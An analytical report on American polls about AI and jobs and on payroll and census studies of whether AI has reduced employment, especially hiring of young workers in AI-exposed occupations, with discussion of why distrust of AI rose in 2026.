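National and personal expectations don't contradict each other. If AI eliminated one job in ten over the next decade and created none, everyone who predicted a lower total would be right, and so would the nine in ten workers who expected to keep their jobs. The questions also cover different periods, since Gallup asked employees about the next five years and the Bentley-Gallup survey asked about the next ten.

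Questions about respondents' own jobs usually exclude students, retired people and others without jobs, but this explains little of the gap. Over 70% of both white-collar and blue-collar workers in the Quinnipiac poll expected fewer opportunities, so the gap is just as wide among workers alone. Triantoro attributes the gap to people finding it easier to predict a tougher market than to picture themselves losing out in it. That is plausible, but these polls can't show whether workers are too confident about themselves or too pessimistic about the country.

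The personal figures are not especially reassuring either. If only half of the 18% were right about their own jobs, AI and automation would eliminate nine in every 100 jobs within five years. In the Quinnipiac polls, fear for jobs in general and fear for one's own job both rose, and the gap between them grew from 35 points to 40.

More people worry about jobs in their household than about their own job. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll completed on 9 June, 53% of respondents worried that AI could put jobs in their household at risk, according to Europe Sun's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*. The household question can cover the jobs of a spouse and grown children, and a retired parent can answer it too.

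Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude AI models, reported in June that 64% of Americans worry about AI causing job loss. Job loss was the most common of 20 fears in every state. YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025, so the answers are about five months older than those in the 2026 Bentley-Gallup wave. The published margin of error of ±0.6 points overstates the result's precision because YouGov's panel is opt-in.

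It is also unclear whether Anthropic's 64% reflects fear for respondents' own jobs or for jobs nationally. Respondents marked the harms that concerned them personally, which could include other people losing their jobs. They then rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone who chose "somewhat worried" or higher, so the figure is best read as the share who were at least somewhat worried about jobs in general.

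Anthropic and Gallup seem to disagree about how using AI affects worry about job loss. Anthropic found that 54% of people who use AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who don't use it. Makridis found that workers who use AI at least several times a week are more than twice as likely to fear losing their own job as those who use it a few times a month or year.

Both findings can be true. A programmer who uses AI all day might think the country will adapt, yet see that the tool can do much of a programmer's work. The comparison groups also differ: Anthropic compared daily users with people who never use AI, while Makridis compared frequent users with occasional ones. Makridis also found more fear in occupations where AI can do a larger share of the tasks, which fits Anthropic's finding that people with postgraduate degrees worry more than people with only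 a high school education.

### What a count of jobs leaves out

The 79% is the share of respondents who expect a lower "total number of jobs". It doesn't measure how large they expect the losses to be, which may be anything from a slight dip to mass unemployment. The question also doesn't cover pay, hiring, the quality of work or how the economy does otherwise.

People have separate expectations about the number of jobs, their pay and how fulfilling they will be. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a survey report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 83% of adults expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, 68% expected most jobs to pay too little for a decent lifestyle, and 62% expected most available jobs to be dull and unfulfilling. Someone who expects low pay or dull work could still answer "no impact" to the Bentley-Gallup question.

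Employers can hire and dismiss many workers while total employment stays the same, and the dismissed workers may not be the ones who get the new jobs. In Kemp's survey, employees of organisations that had adopted AI were more likely than others to report that their employer was expanding its workforce (34% compared with 28%), and also more likely to report that it was cutting staff (23% compared with 16%).

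JFF (2026), a non-profit that works on education and employment, found that 26% of respondents thought AI had made it harder for them to get a job, 28% thought it had made it easier and 46% saw no effect. But 44% of those aged 16 to 34 had considered changing careers because of AI, compared with 4% of workers aged 55 and over. Young people may therefore be reacting to AI in ways that forecasts of national job numbers don't measure.

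Views on how AI will affect the quality of work depend on whether the question is about workers in general or the respondent's own job. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026), a June poll for the progressive economic policy group Groundwork Collaborative, found that two-thirds of workers expected AI to make workers' experience worse. The negative answer combined job losses with greater pressure on workers, so it is unclear which of these respondents had in mind. Asked about their own jobs, nearly half of workers with a college degree thought AI would help them and improve the job, compared with one in five of those with a high school education or less.

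Americans can also expect AI to speed up economic growth without creating more jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an online CivicScience poll of more than 7,300 adults, conducted in October. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 10 points on whether AI will speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by 30 points on whether it will create more jobs. Berkowitz describes this as a gap between AI's collective and individual effects, but both questions are about the whole economy, so the gap is between growth and employment. Someone who expects strong growth and fewer jobs may not worry about losing their own.

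## What employment records show

In May 2026, 79% of US adults predicted job losses from AI over the period to 2036, so nobody can confirm or refute their forecast yet. Employment records up to late 2026 show no general loss of jobs to AI. However, hiring has weakened for people in their early twenties in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused.

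Even in 2036, the total number of jobs won't by itself show how AI has affected employment. The survey asks what effect AI will have, which implies a comparison with an economy without AI. Total employment could rise even if AI kept it lower than it would otherwise have been, or fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

Monthly totals are especially poor evidence of AI's effect on jobs because they also reflect everything else in the economy. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). A month later, Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported a small loss where forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%.

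### How researchers look for an effect

Researchers instead compare occupations by their estimated exposure, meaning how much of each occupation's work AI could do. Eloundou and colleagues published one widely used set of ratings in 2024. They used the AI model GPT-4 to rate how far a language model could automate each task in an occupation. Combining the task ratings gives a score for the occupation. Researchers sort occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, and follow employment in each group from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

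If AI is replacing workers, employment should grow more slowly in the groups exposed to it. Comparing ages provides a further check, because a slump in demand for accountants should affect 45-year-olds as well as 23-year-olds. A decline only among young accountants would need another explanation.

The method has two main weaknesses. Exposure measures what work AI could do, but employers may not be using it for that work. Exposed occupations also tend to be better-paid office jobs that require a degree, so anything else that hurt educated office workers after 2022 could look like an effect of AI.

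### Young workers in exposed occupations

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) applied this method to records from the payroll company ADP. The August 2026 version covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026.

| Group of workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026, % |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6 |
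| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4 |
| Ages 22 to 25, all occupations | −2 |
| Ages 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | −11 |
| Ages 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | +10 |

The study's main figure is a 19% shortfall in employment for young workers in exposed occupations. For every 100 of these workers in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. If their employment had grown as fast as that of young workers in less exposed occupations, there would have been 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110.

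About half of the 19% shortfall comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers' jobs disappeared. The gap can widen without any change in the number of young people at work, because a graduate who becomes a care worker instead of a programmer lowers employment in the more exposed occupations and raises it in the less exposed ones. The two most exposed groups made up 57% of the age group's employment in 2022. Their decline lowered total employment at that age by about six points, and growth elsewhere made up about four.

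Employment among workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%. The shortfall among young workers widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, and Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026), "It's not going away." The headline figures in earlier versions of the study, 13% and 16%, were calculated differently and don't belong in the same series.

Employers appear to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in occupations highly exposed to AI as in those with little exposure. Over the same period, a gap in hiring rates opened between these two groups of occupations.

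The best evidence that AI is involved comes from data on how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on the tasks people give its Claude models, separating requests to do a task from requests for help with one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude mostly does the task, but found no similar decline where it mostly helps. It is not obvious why a general hiring slump would produce this difference.

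The size of the effect is much less certain, because ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth in the ADP records. In the American Community Survey, a large official household survey, the relative fall was only two points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of one.

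The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree mostly on education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the disagreement, but the 19% shortfall still can't be applied to the whole country.

### Recent graduates in official data

Official statistics don't show a jump in graduate unemployment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey up to August 2026. They looked at people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers.

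Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike that summer. It also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking raised the rate by nearly two points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026.

The result is reassuring about graduates as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about those in exposed fields, because the survey includes few people of any one age and occupation and could miss a moderate effect. Unemployment figures also count a programmer who takes a job in a shop as employed.

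Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, come closer to measuring that kind of setback. They scored college majors by the occupations that graduates typically entered before language models spread, so employers' later use of AI could not affect the scores. They then followed graduates in a Census Bureau dataset and report that initial employment fell by five percentage points among those from the most exposed majors and earnings fell by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, likened the job market for computer science graduates to that of a major recession.

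Lee Tucker, one of the three economists behind the study of majors, also found that exposed industries hired fewer early-career workers immediately after ChatGPT's release. Some of that trend may have begun earlier, according to *AI economic indicators June 2026 update* (2026), a research note on the Stanford payroll data.

In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, takes the opposite view, that exposure to AI does not appear to be behind young graduates' weak job market. It points out that young graduates were more likely in 2017 than now to be in jobs that don't require a degree, which is useful evidence against claims of an unprecedented crisis. But in 2017 the economy was still recovering slowly from the 2008 recession, so the comparison can't show whether AI has made things worse since 2022.

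### The labour market as a whole

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the shares in the occupations most exposed to it should shrink. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the lab's first study, which found a broadly stable labour market over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had hardly changed, and NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* adds that the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs was not rising.

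The lab reached much the same conclusion on 14 October 2026. It found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

Yale's findings are compatible with Stanford's. People aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them worked in exposed occupations. An 11% fall in the number of these exposed workers would lower total employment by about 0.6%, which is easy to miss among ordinary changes in the labour market. Job losses spread evenly across all occupations also wouldn't change the occupational mix, although AI is unlikely to have that effect.

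In November, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US published a more pessimistic estimate. They calculated that the country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. The researchers attribute this shortfall to people never being hired, rather than to layoffs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

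RAISE US has a stake in the subject. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) describes it as a non-profit with more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

The drop of 700,000 is a count, but the 1.5 million shortfall depends on the trend line. If the trend line rose 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019, the shortfall would shrink by more than 200,000. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. According to a February summary on the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) page, job losses in the main white-collar industries began in late 2022. ChatGPT had only just been released then, so something else must have started the decline.

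The report's job-posting figures are closer to a test of AI's effect because they compare industries. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while in the broader economy it was virtually unchanged. The difference is modest. If entry-level jobs normally made up 20% of postings, the share would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%.

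### Other explanations for weak hiring

Several other changes could have reduced the hiring of young graduates at about the same time. The Stanford study tests more of these changes than the other studies do, by adjusting for how strongly each one affects different occupations. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with those in the fifth least exposed, at firms with records going back to 2018.

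| Adjustment | Employment change in the most exposed fifth relative to the least exposed, points | Margin of error, points |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | ±7.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | ±8.0 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | ±9.0 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | ±10.4 |
| All three | −8.0 | ±11.2 |

Higher interest rates discourage hiring, and rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. But adjusting for them hardly changes the gap, because the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction work, tend to have little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates started to fall. The measure of sensitivity to rates comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate the effect on office work.

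A general hiring slowdown could hurt young people even if it affected all employers equally. Rodgers and Kassens, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in 2026, blame the business cycle and a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market, which shuts out newcomers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that a slowdown may matter more in exposed occupations, because people often enter them after college. But they find a similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree, where exposed and less exposed occupations differ less in this respect.

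Over-hiring during the pandemic could plausibly explain the decline in technology jobs, but removing technology firms or computer occupations from the payroll data changes the results little. The timing also fits poorly. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and had lost that gain by November 2022. A correction for over-hiring should have ended then, but relative employment fell another 17 points.

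The evidence on whether remote work explains weak junior hiring is more mixed. Employers may be reluctant to train inexperienced people they rarely meet. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, and found that the link between AI and weak junior hiring became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. The Stanford team repeated this analysis as closely as it could on payroll data, and the link with AI remained. It also found slower growth in AI-exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. But Fairlie and Wu found some sign that graduate unemployment in 2026 was related to remote work.

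Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees makes the biggest difference, halving the gap and leaving it within its margin of error. This could mean that something other than AI hurt educated young people, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It could also mean that the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right, and the Stanford team presents its results as descriptive rather than as proof that AI caused the decline.

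### The national forecast and young people's worries

The records support young people's worries about starting a career more than the expectation of fewer jobs nationally. Several sources point to weaker hiring or lower pay for people entering fields exposed to AI. None of them shows that AI has reduced total employment, although a small reduction would be hard to detect.

That support doesn't extend to everyone under 30. Among workers aged 26 to 30, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about five points, which is within the margin of error. Employment has grown for young people in less exposed occupations. A 23-year-old looking for a first programming job has much more reason for concern than a 28-year-old nurse, but the Bentley-Gallup survey puts both in the same under-30 group.

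### How many people know someone who lost a job

Payroll records show no rise in young workers leaving jobs exposed to AI. This seems hard to reconcile with a poll by Axios and Generation Lab, reported in Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults*, in which 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 said that they or someone they know had lost a job because of AI.

The 27% is not a rate of job loss, however. One dismissed worker may have dozens of friends, relatives and former colleagues who can all truthfully answer yes. If each respondent knows 100 workers and a fraction f of workers have lost a job to AI, the share who know at least one is

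1 − (1 − f)^100

This equals 27% when f is about 0.3%, or three in every 1,000 workers. The real figure could be higher because layoffs often affect people who know each other, or lower if respondents know more than 100 workers. A rare event can still produce a large percentage on this question.

Respondents may also be wrong about the cause. A company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has called AI a convenient scapegoat for downsizing. But AI probably did cause some of the losses. Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence in California unemployment insurance claims of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI.

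Axios notes that research finds far fewer job losses from AI than people believe. But the poll asked only about losing a job, and the best-supported effect of AI so far is that some young people don't get hired. A graduate who can't find a job because of AI could still answer no.

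## Explanations for the change

Nobody has established why the share of Americans who say AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year. The survey's published questions don't cover people's reasons, so the proposed explanations come from Bentley academics, Gallup's commentary and patterns in other polls. Of these explanations, growing distrust of technology companies fits the timing of the rise best, while growing knowledge of AI fits it least well.

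Whatever caused the rise must have changed between May 2025 and May 2026. An explanation is more convincing if it also accounts for the nine-point fall in the harm share between 2023 and 2024, although the two changes may have had different causes.

### Knowledge of AI

In 2026, 70% of adults called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. The rise has a margin of error of about ±3.2 points, so it is probably real. Gallup reports that familiarity and negative views both increased in every age group, which could suggest that people come to dislike AI as they learn more about it.

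Bentley-Gallup (2023) said that a "knowledge deficit" might explain why people didn't trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The next year, the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell, and in Bentley-Gallup (2024) Stephanie Marken, a senior partner at Gallup, linked the fall to growing familiarity with AI. That share then went back up while familiarity kept growing, so familiarity can't explain both changes.

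Two national totals can also rise together without the same people being behind both. Suppose people who call themselves knowledgeable and people who don't had each kept their 2024 opinions, and only the sizes of the two groups had changed. The harm share would then have risen by

0.06 × (harm share among the knowledgeable − harm share among everyone else)

Even a 50-point gap between the groups, which is implausibly large, would add only three points. The national rise was eight.

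The 2024 wave shows no sign of such a gap. People who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about AI were as likely as adults overall to say it does more harm than good, and more likely to say it does more good than harm. Nearly 70% of them had little or no trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, compared with 77% of all adults. Gallup (2024) adds that people who know more about AI are generally less concerned about its effects.

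Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll is more recent, and its results are mixed.

| Self-rated knowledge of AI | Share of adults, % | Very concerned about AI, % | Expect more harm than good in daily life, % | Expect more good than harm, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 14 | 50 | 54 | 40 |
| A good amount | 31 | 39 | 53 | 40 |
| Just some | 34 | 35 | 55 | 33 |
| Hardly anything | 19 | 31 | 61 | 22 |

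People who say they know more about AI seem to have stronger feelings about it, both concern and excitement. Those who say they know a great deal are the most likely to be very concerned. The 19-point gap between them and people who say they know hardly anything is larger than its margin of error, which is probably about 11 points. They are also the most likely to be very excited (12%, compared with 3% of the least knowledgeable). Despite their concern, they are no more likely than others to expect AI to do more harm than good, and they are nearly twice as likely as the least knowledgeable to expect more good than harm.

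Knowledgeable people were less likely to expect AI to do more harm than good, but even this may have little to do with their knowledge. In the same poll, 60% of people in households earning under $50,000 expected more harm than good, compared with 41% of those in households earning over $200,000. People with high incomes also tend to rate their knowledge of AI more highly. They may view AI more favourably because they expect to gain from it, whatever they know about it. Quinnipiac University doesn't publish results that separate the effects of income and knowledge.

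People's ratings of their own knowledge are also a poor guide to what they know. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on an online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Of those surveyed, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Respondents then judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and scored 48% on average, about what they would get by tossing a coin for each answer. Among people who use AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49%.

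The Rutgers respondents came from an opt-in panel, so the percentages may not match the whole country. If Gallup's respondents are similar, though, the rise from 64% to 70% may reflect growing confidence more than understanding. Worry hardly varied with use in the Rutgers survey, where half of all adults and 48% of daily users described themselves as worried about AI.

Frequent users of AI are somewhat more likely than adults overall to support slowing its development. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), an opt-in survey of 1,000 adults in August, found that 78% of daily users supported pausing or slowing development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully, compared with 72% of all adults. People who use AI less were more often unsure, but no more likely to oppose a pause or slowdown.

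People can support a pause without disliking AI. Among daily users, 72% said a pause would increase their trust in AI models. Daily users were more likely than adults overall to want an industry coalition to monitor AI safety (29% compared with 18%), and people hostile to AI would be unlikely to want the industry to supervise itself.

#### Tested knowledge and the wish to use AI

The strongest support for the idea that people who know more about AI like it less seems to come from marketing research. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies of AI literacy, or what people know about AI. One compared 27 countries, and most of the others gave people a test of 17 or 25 questions. People with lower literacy were more willing to use AI. By contrast, all 36 executives the researchers surveyed at a European insurance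 company had said they would aim AI products at customers who know more.

The researchers' explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. A program that judges how funny a joke is may seem to have a sense of humour, which inspires awe. In the last study, the researchers varied how much tasks seemed to need human qualities. People with lower AI literacy preferred AI more for tasks that seemed to need those qualities, and people with higher AI literacy preferred it more for tasks that didn't.

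These studies measure how much people want to use AI, whereas Bentley-Gallup asks whether AI does harm. Tully and colleagues found the reverse pattern on beliefs closer to that question, with people of higher AI literacy generally considering AI more capable and more ethical, and fearing it less. The studies also didn't randomly assign people to learn about AI, so they can't show that learning about it changes opinions.

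Even the link with use is narrower than the title suggests. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed the third study, which asked 401 people how often they had used five kinds of AI tool. For image generators, design services and other tools that don't mainly produce text, the odds of having tried one fell by about a third with each standard deviation of extra literacy. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the link was weak, and it was statistically significant with one set of control variables but not with another. ChatGPT is probably closer than those other tools to what most people now think of as AI.

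According to Rutgers, the share of adults who have used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in 2026. If knowledge were making AI seem less magical and therefore less appealing, people should be using it less.

### Fear for jobs

The jobs explanation is better supported, because the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by six points in the same year that the share who say AI does more harm than good rose by eight. Bentley's Marco Marabelli gives expected job losses as one reason for young people's distrust.

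The two opinions are also correlated among individuals. In 2024, 88% of people who saw more harm than good in AI expected it to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 59% of those who saw more good than harm. But this doesn't show which belief came first. Some people may decide that AI is harmful because they expect layoffs. Others may dislike AI because of fake videos or cheating in schools, and then find gloomy forecasts about jobs easier to believe. A person who is pessimistic about the economy, or about most things, may give the negative answer to both questions without either belief affecting the other.

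The link is also too weak to explain much of the rise, even if job fears caused all of it. The 2024 figures imply that 36% of people who expected job losses saw more harm than good (0.31 × 0.88 / 0.75), as did 15% of everyone else (0.31 × 0.12 / 0.25). If those two shares had stayed the same while the number of people expecting losses grew by six points, the harm share would have risen by

0.06 × (36 − 15)

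or about 1.3 points. Causation in the other direction doesn't do much better. An eight-point rise in the harm share would have added about 1.5 points to the share expecting job losses.

This calculation can't measure how strongly people feel. A worker who in 2025 expected a few job losses and in 2026 expected mass unemployment would have given the same answer about jobs both times, but might have changed their mind about whether AI is harmful. In 2025, most adults already expected job losses, so their fears could have grown a good deal without changing their answers about jobs.

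Views of harm also improved in 2024, while expectations about jobs did not change. According to Gallup, the harm share fell most among people aged 45 to 59, from 47% to 34%. In that group, 79% expected job losses in 2023 and 75% still did in 2025.

The survey gives no sign that worry about jobs started young people's turn against AI. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of under-30s who said AI does more harm than good rose from 30% to 36%, while the share who expected job losses fell from about two-thirds to 62%. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Worry about jobs could still have added to the shift in 2026, when both figures rose sharply.

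### A wider loss of goodwill

Americans also became more negative about business and government in 2026, so their view of AI may be part of a broader change in mood.

| % of US adults | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses have a positive impact on people's lives | 55 | 63 | 63 | 65 | 61 |
| Federal government is effective at improving people's lives | 39 | 43 | 47 | 51 | 43 |
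| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly | – | 21 | 23 | 31 | 27 |
| AI does more harm than good | – | 40 | 31 | 31 | 39 |

Positive views of business fell four points, just over the margin of error of about 3.7 points for that change. Positive views of the federal government fell eight points, about twice the margin for that change and as much as the harm share rose. Chalfant (2026), in *Fewer say US federal government improves their lives, poll finds*, called the fall for the government significant.

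Trust in businesses to use AI follows the same pattern as the first two rows, rising until 2025 and then falling. Respondents in 2025 were also unusually positive in other ways. That year, Bentley-Gallup found that support for companies taking public stances had risen from 38% to 51%, and that the share of people noticing a decline in affordability had fallen from 80% to 69%. These results support the idea that trust on AI rises and falls with the general mood. They would also fit a 2025 sample that happened to be a little more cheerful than the country.

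The share of Americans who say AI does more harm than good fits the pattern less well. It fell by nine points in 2024, when views of business didn't change, and stayed the same in 2025, when views of government and trust in businesses on AI improved.

The share of respondents who said that businesses with diverse workforces are more innovative rose from 64% to 75% in 2026, so respondents weren't more negative about everything. A sample of unusually gloomy people would be unlikely to produce that result.

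Other polls show distrust of institutions, but much of it predates the change in opinion about AI. Axios' *Near-record share of Americans see big business as greatest threat to U.S* (2026) described distrust of companies as rising steadily. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reported record lows in October for all three branches of government. In June, Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* put average confidence in 14 institutions at 27%, and that average has been below 30% for five years. Such a small change can't explain swings of eight or nine points in the harm share.

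#### Technology companies

In Gallup's June poll, the share of Americans with very little or no confidence in large technology companies rose sharply, from 32% in 2025 to 41% in 2026. Gallup found no comparable rise for any other institution it rated. If both polls had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the nine-point rise would be around five points. Only 20% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in these companies, down from 32% in 2020.

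This rise matches the rise in the harm share more closely in size and timing than anything else in these surveys does. This suggests that Americans became more suspicious of the technology industry in particular. In March, 47% told Quinnipiac University that the people and organisations leading AI development don't represent their interests, while 5% said they do. Among people who said they know a great deal about AI, 64% felt unrepresented.

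But it is just as plausible that AI turned people against technology companies. The largest of these companies now build or sell AI, so someone who came to fear AI would have good reason to lose confidence in them. Bentley University suggests a similar effect for business as a whole, writing that support for business "fades as prices rise and doubts about AI increase".

Distrust of government could also make AI seem more dangerous, since people may doubt that anyone will control it. The share of adults who think the government isn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, a rise slightly larger than the margin of error. The share who say businesses aren't open enough about their use of AI barely changed, at 76%, so companies' lack of openness doesn't seem to have caused the latest shift. Gallup has recommended greater openness since 2024, when 57% of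 respondents picked it as one of the best ways to reduce concern, and that may still be good advice.

Party politics has changed who trusts AI, but it has had less effect on how many people do. In the Rutgers surveys, confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats between late 2024 and 2026, while it rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Overall confidence barely changed, at 46% in 2026, but the share of adults angry at AI rose from 19% to 30%.

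Bentley and Gallup could use data they already have to check whether a loss of goodwill towards business explains the change. If it does, people with the same opinion of business should have the same opinion of AI in 2026 as in 2025. If the share of people who say AI does more harm than good rose just as much among those who still think well of business, the explanation fails. The published results don't include this comparison, so the explanation remains untested.

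### Electricity, water and data centres

Marabelli also points to the environment. In his comment on the 2026 results, he says that young people care more about environmental problems than older people do, and that AI contributes to global warming because data centres need large amounts of electricity and water.

He is right about the age difference. In the 2024 wave, 69% of adults under 30 called it extremely important for businesses to operate in an environmentally sustainable way, compared with 57% to 60% in the older age groups. But in that wave, adults under 30 were also less likely than older adults to say AI does more harm than good, so caring about the environment can't by itself have turned them against AI two years later. They would also have had to learn more about AI's energy use, or start to worry more about it.

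The public controversy over data centres may well help explain the change. In December 2025, Just Capital (2025) warned that rising electricity and water bills would probably further strain public trust in AI. Only 17% of the corporate leaders it surveyed were including environmental impact in their plans for AI. By March 2026, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one.

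When Quinnipiac offered the opponents three possible reasons for their opposition, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Higher electricity bills affect people of every age, so they could help explain why the harm share also rose among older adults. They are a weaker explanation for the sharper change among young people, who are less likely to own a home and pay all of its bills.

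The best evidence against this explanation comes from Annenberg's repeat interviews in 2026. Opposition to nearby data centres rose sharply between interviews, but the share of people expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country didn't. The first interviews took place in February and March 2026, though, so the results can't rule out an effect in the second half of 2025. The published Bentley-Gallup questions don't mention AI's energy use, so the survey can't test Marabelli's suggestion.

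### Doubts about how well AI works

The survey gives little support to another possible explanation, that people think less of AI because it disappointed them. Fewer respondents than in 2023 say that AI is worse than people at driving a car or giving financial or medical advice. Opinion of its hiring recommendations hardly changed. The share who rate AI above people at helping students with homework rose from 26% to 29%.

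Gallup compares only 2023 and 2026 on these tasks, and the share of people who said AI does more harm than good was almost the same in those two years. So people's opinion of AI's abilities could have risen until 2025 and then fallen. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 21% of adults thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time, which Quinnipiac describes as largely unchanged from April 2025. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose by 11 points.

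Disappointment with AI may have contributed to the change among young people, though it explains little of the change among adults as a whole. In Gallup's study of 14-to-29-year-olds, fewer said in 2026 than in 2025 that AI helps them work faster.

Many objections to AI don't depend on how well it performs. Quinnipiac asked people to imagine that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted both the AI and a human, and 14% wanted only a human. The Rutgers survey asked about decisions on hiring, loans, college admissions, parole and priority for medical procedures. For each, fewer than one in ten people would let AI decide alone, and about half (45% to 54%) wanted no use of AI at all.

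Better performance could make people more worried about AI. A system that gives financial advice as well as a person does is more useful to customers, but also more threatening to financial advisers. The survey's results fit this idea, but Gallup hasn't published separate figures on perceived harm for people who rate AI's abilities highly and people who don't.

### Experiments and repeat interviews

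An experiment can show cause and effect in a way these polls can't. Researchers randomly assign some people to receive information about AI or to use it for a period, then compare their opinions with those of people who got something else. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants answer questions about AI, read a randomly assigned packet of articles and other material, and then answer again. Four of the packets cover two kinds of AI system, each described either in language that makes it sound human or in plainer terms. A fifth, called "Doomsday", collects articles about severe, large-scale risks. Comparing the groups can show whether the wording or the alarming articles change opinions immediately.

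Experiments of this kind are less suited to explaining a change that took up to a year, because participants read what the researchers give them and answer soon afterwards. In ordinary life, people choose much of what they read, forget most of it and come across opposing views. An experiment could show that alarming news can change minds, but not that it did in 2025 or 2026. To show that, researchers would also need to know how much more of this news people saw.

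The fourth study in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), conducted with OpenAI, had participants talk to an AI system every day for a month. It randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. This design can show how the subject of the conversations affects people's later preferences for using AI. The result would not settle why the share of respondents who see AI as harmful rose, because someone can come to prefer a chatbot for advice and still think that AI harms the country.

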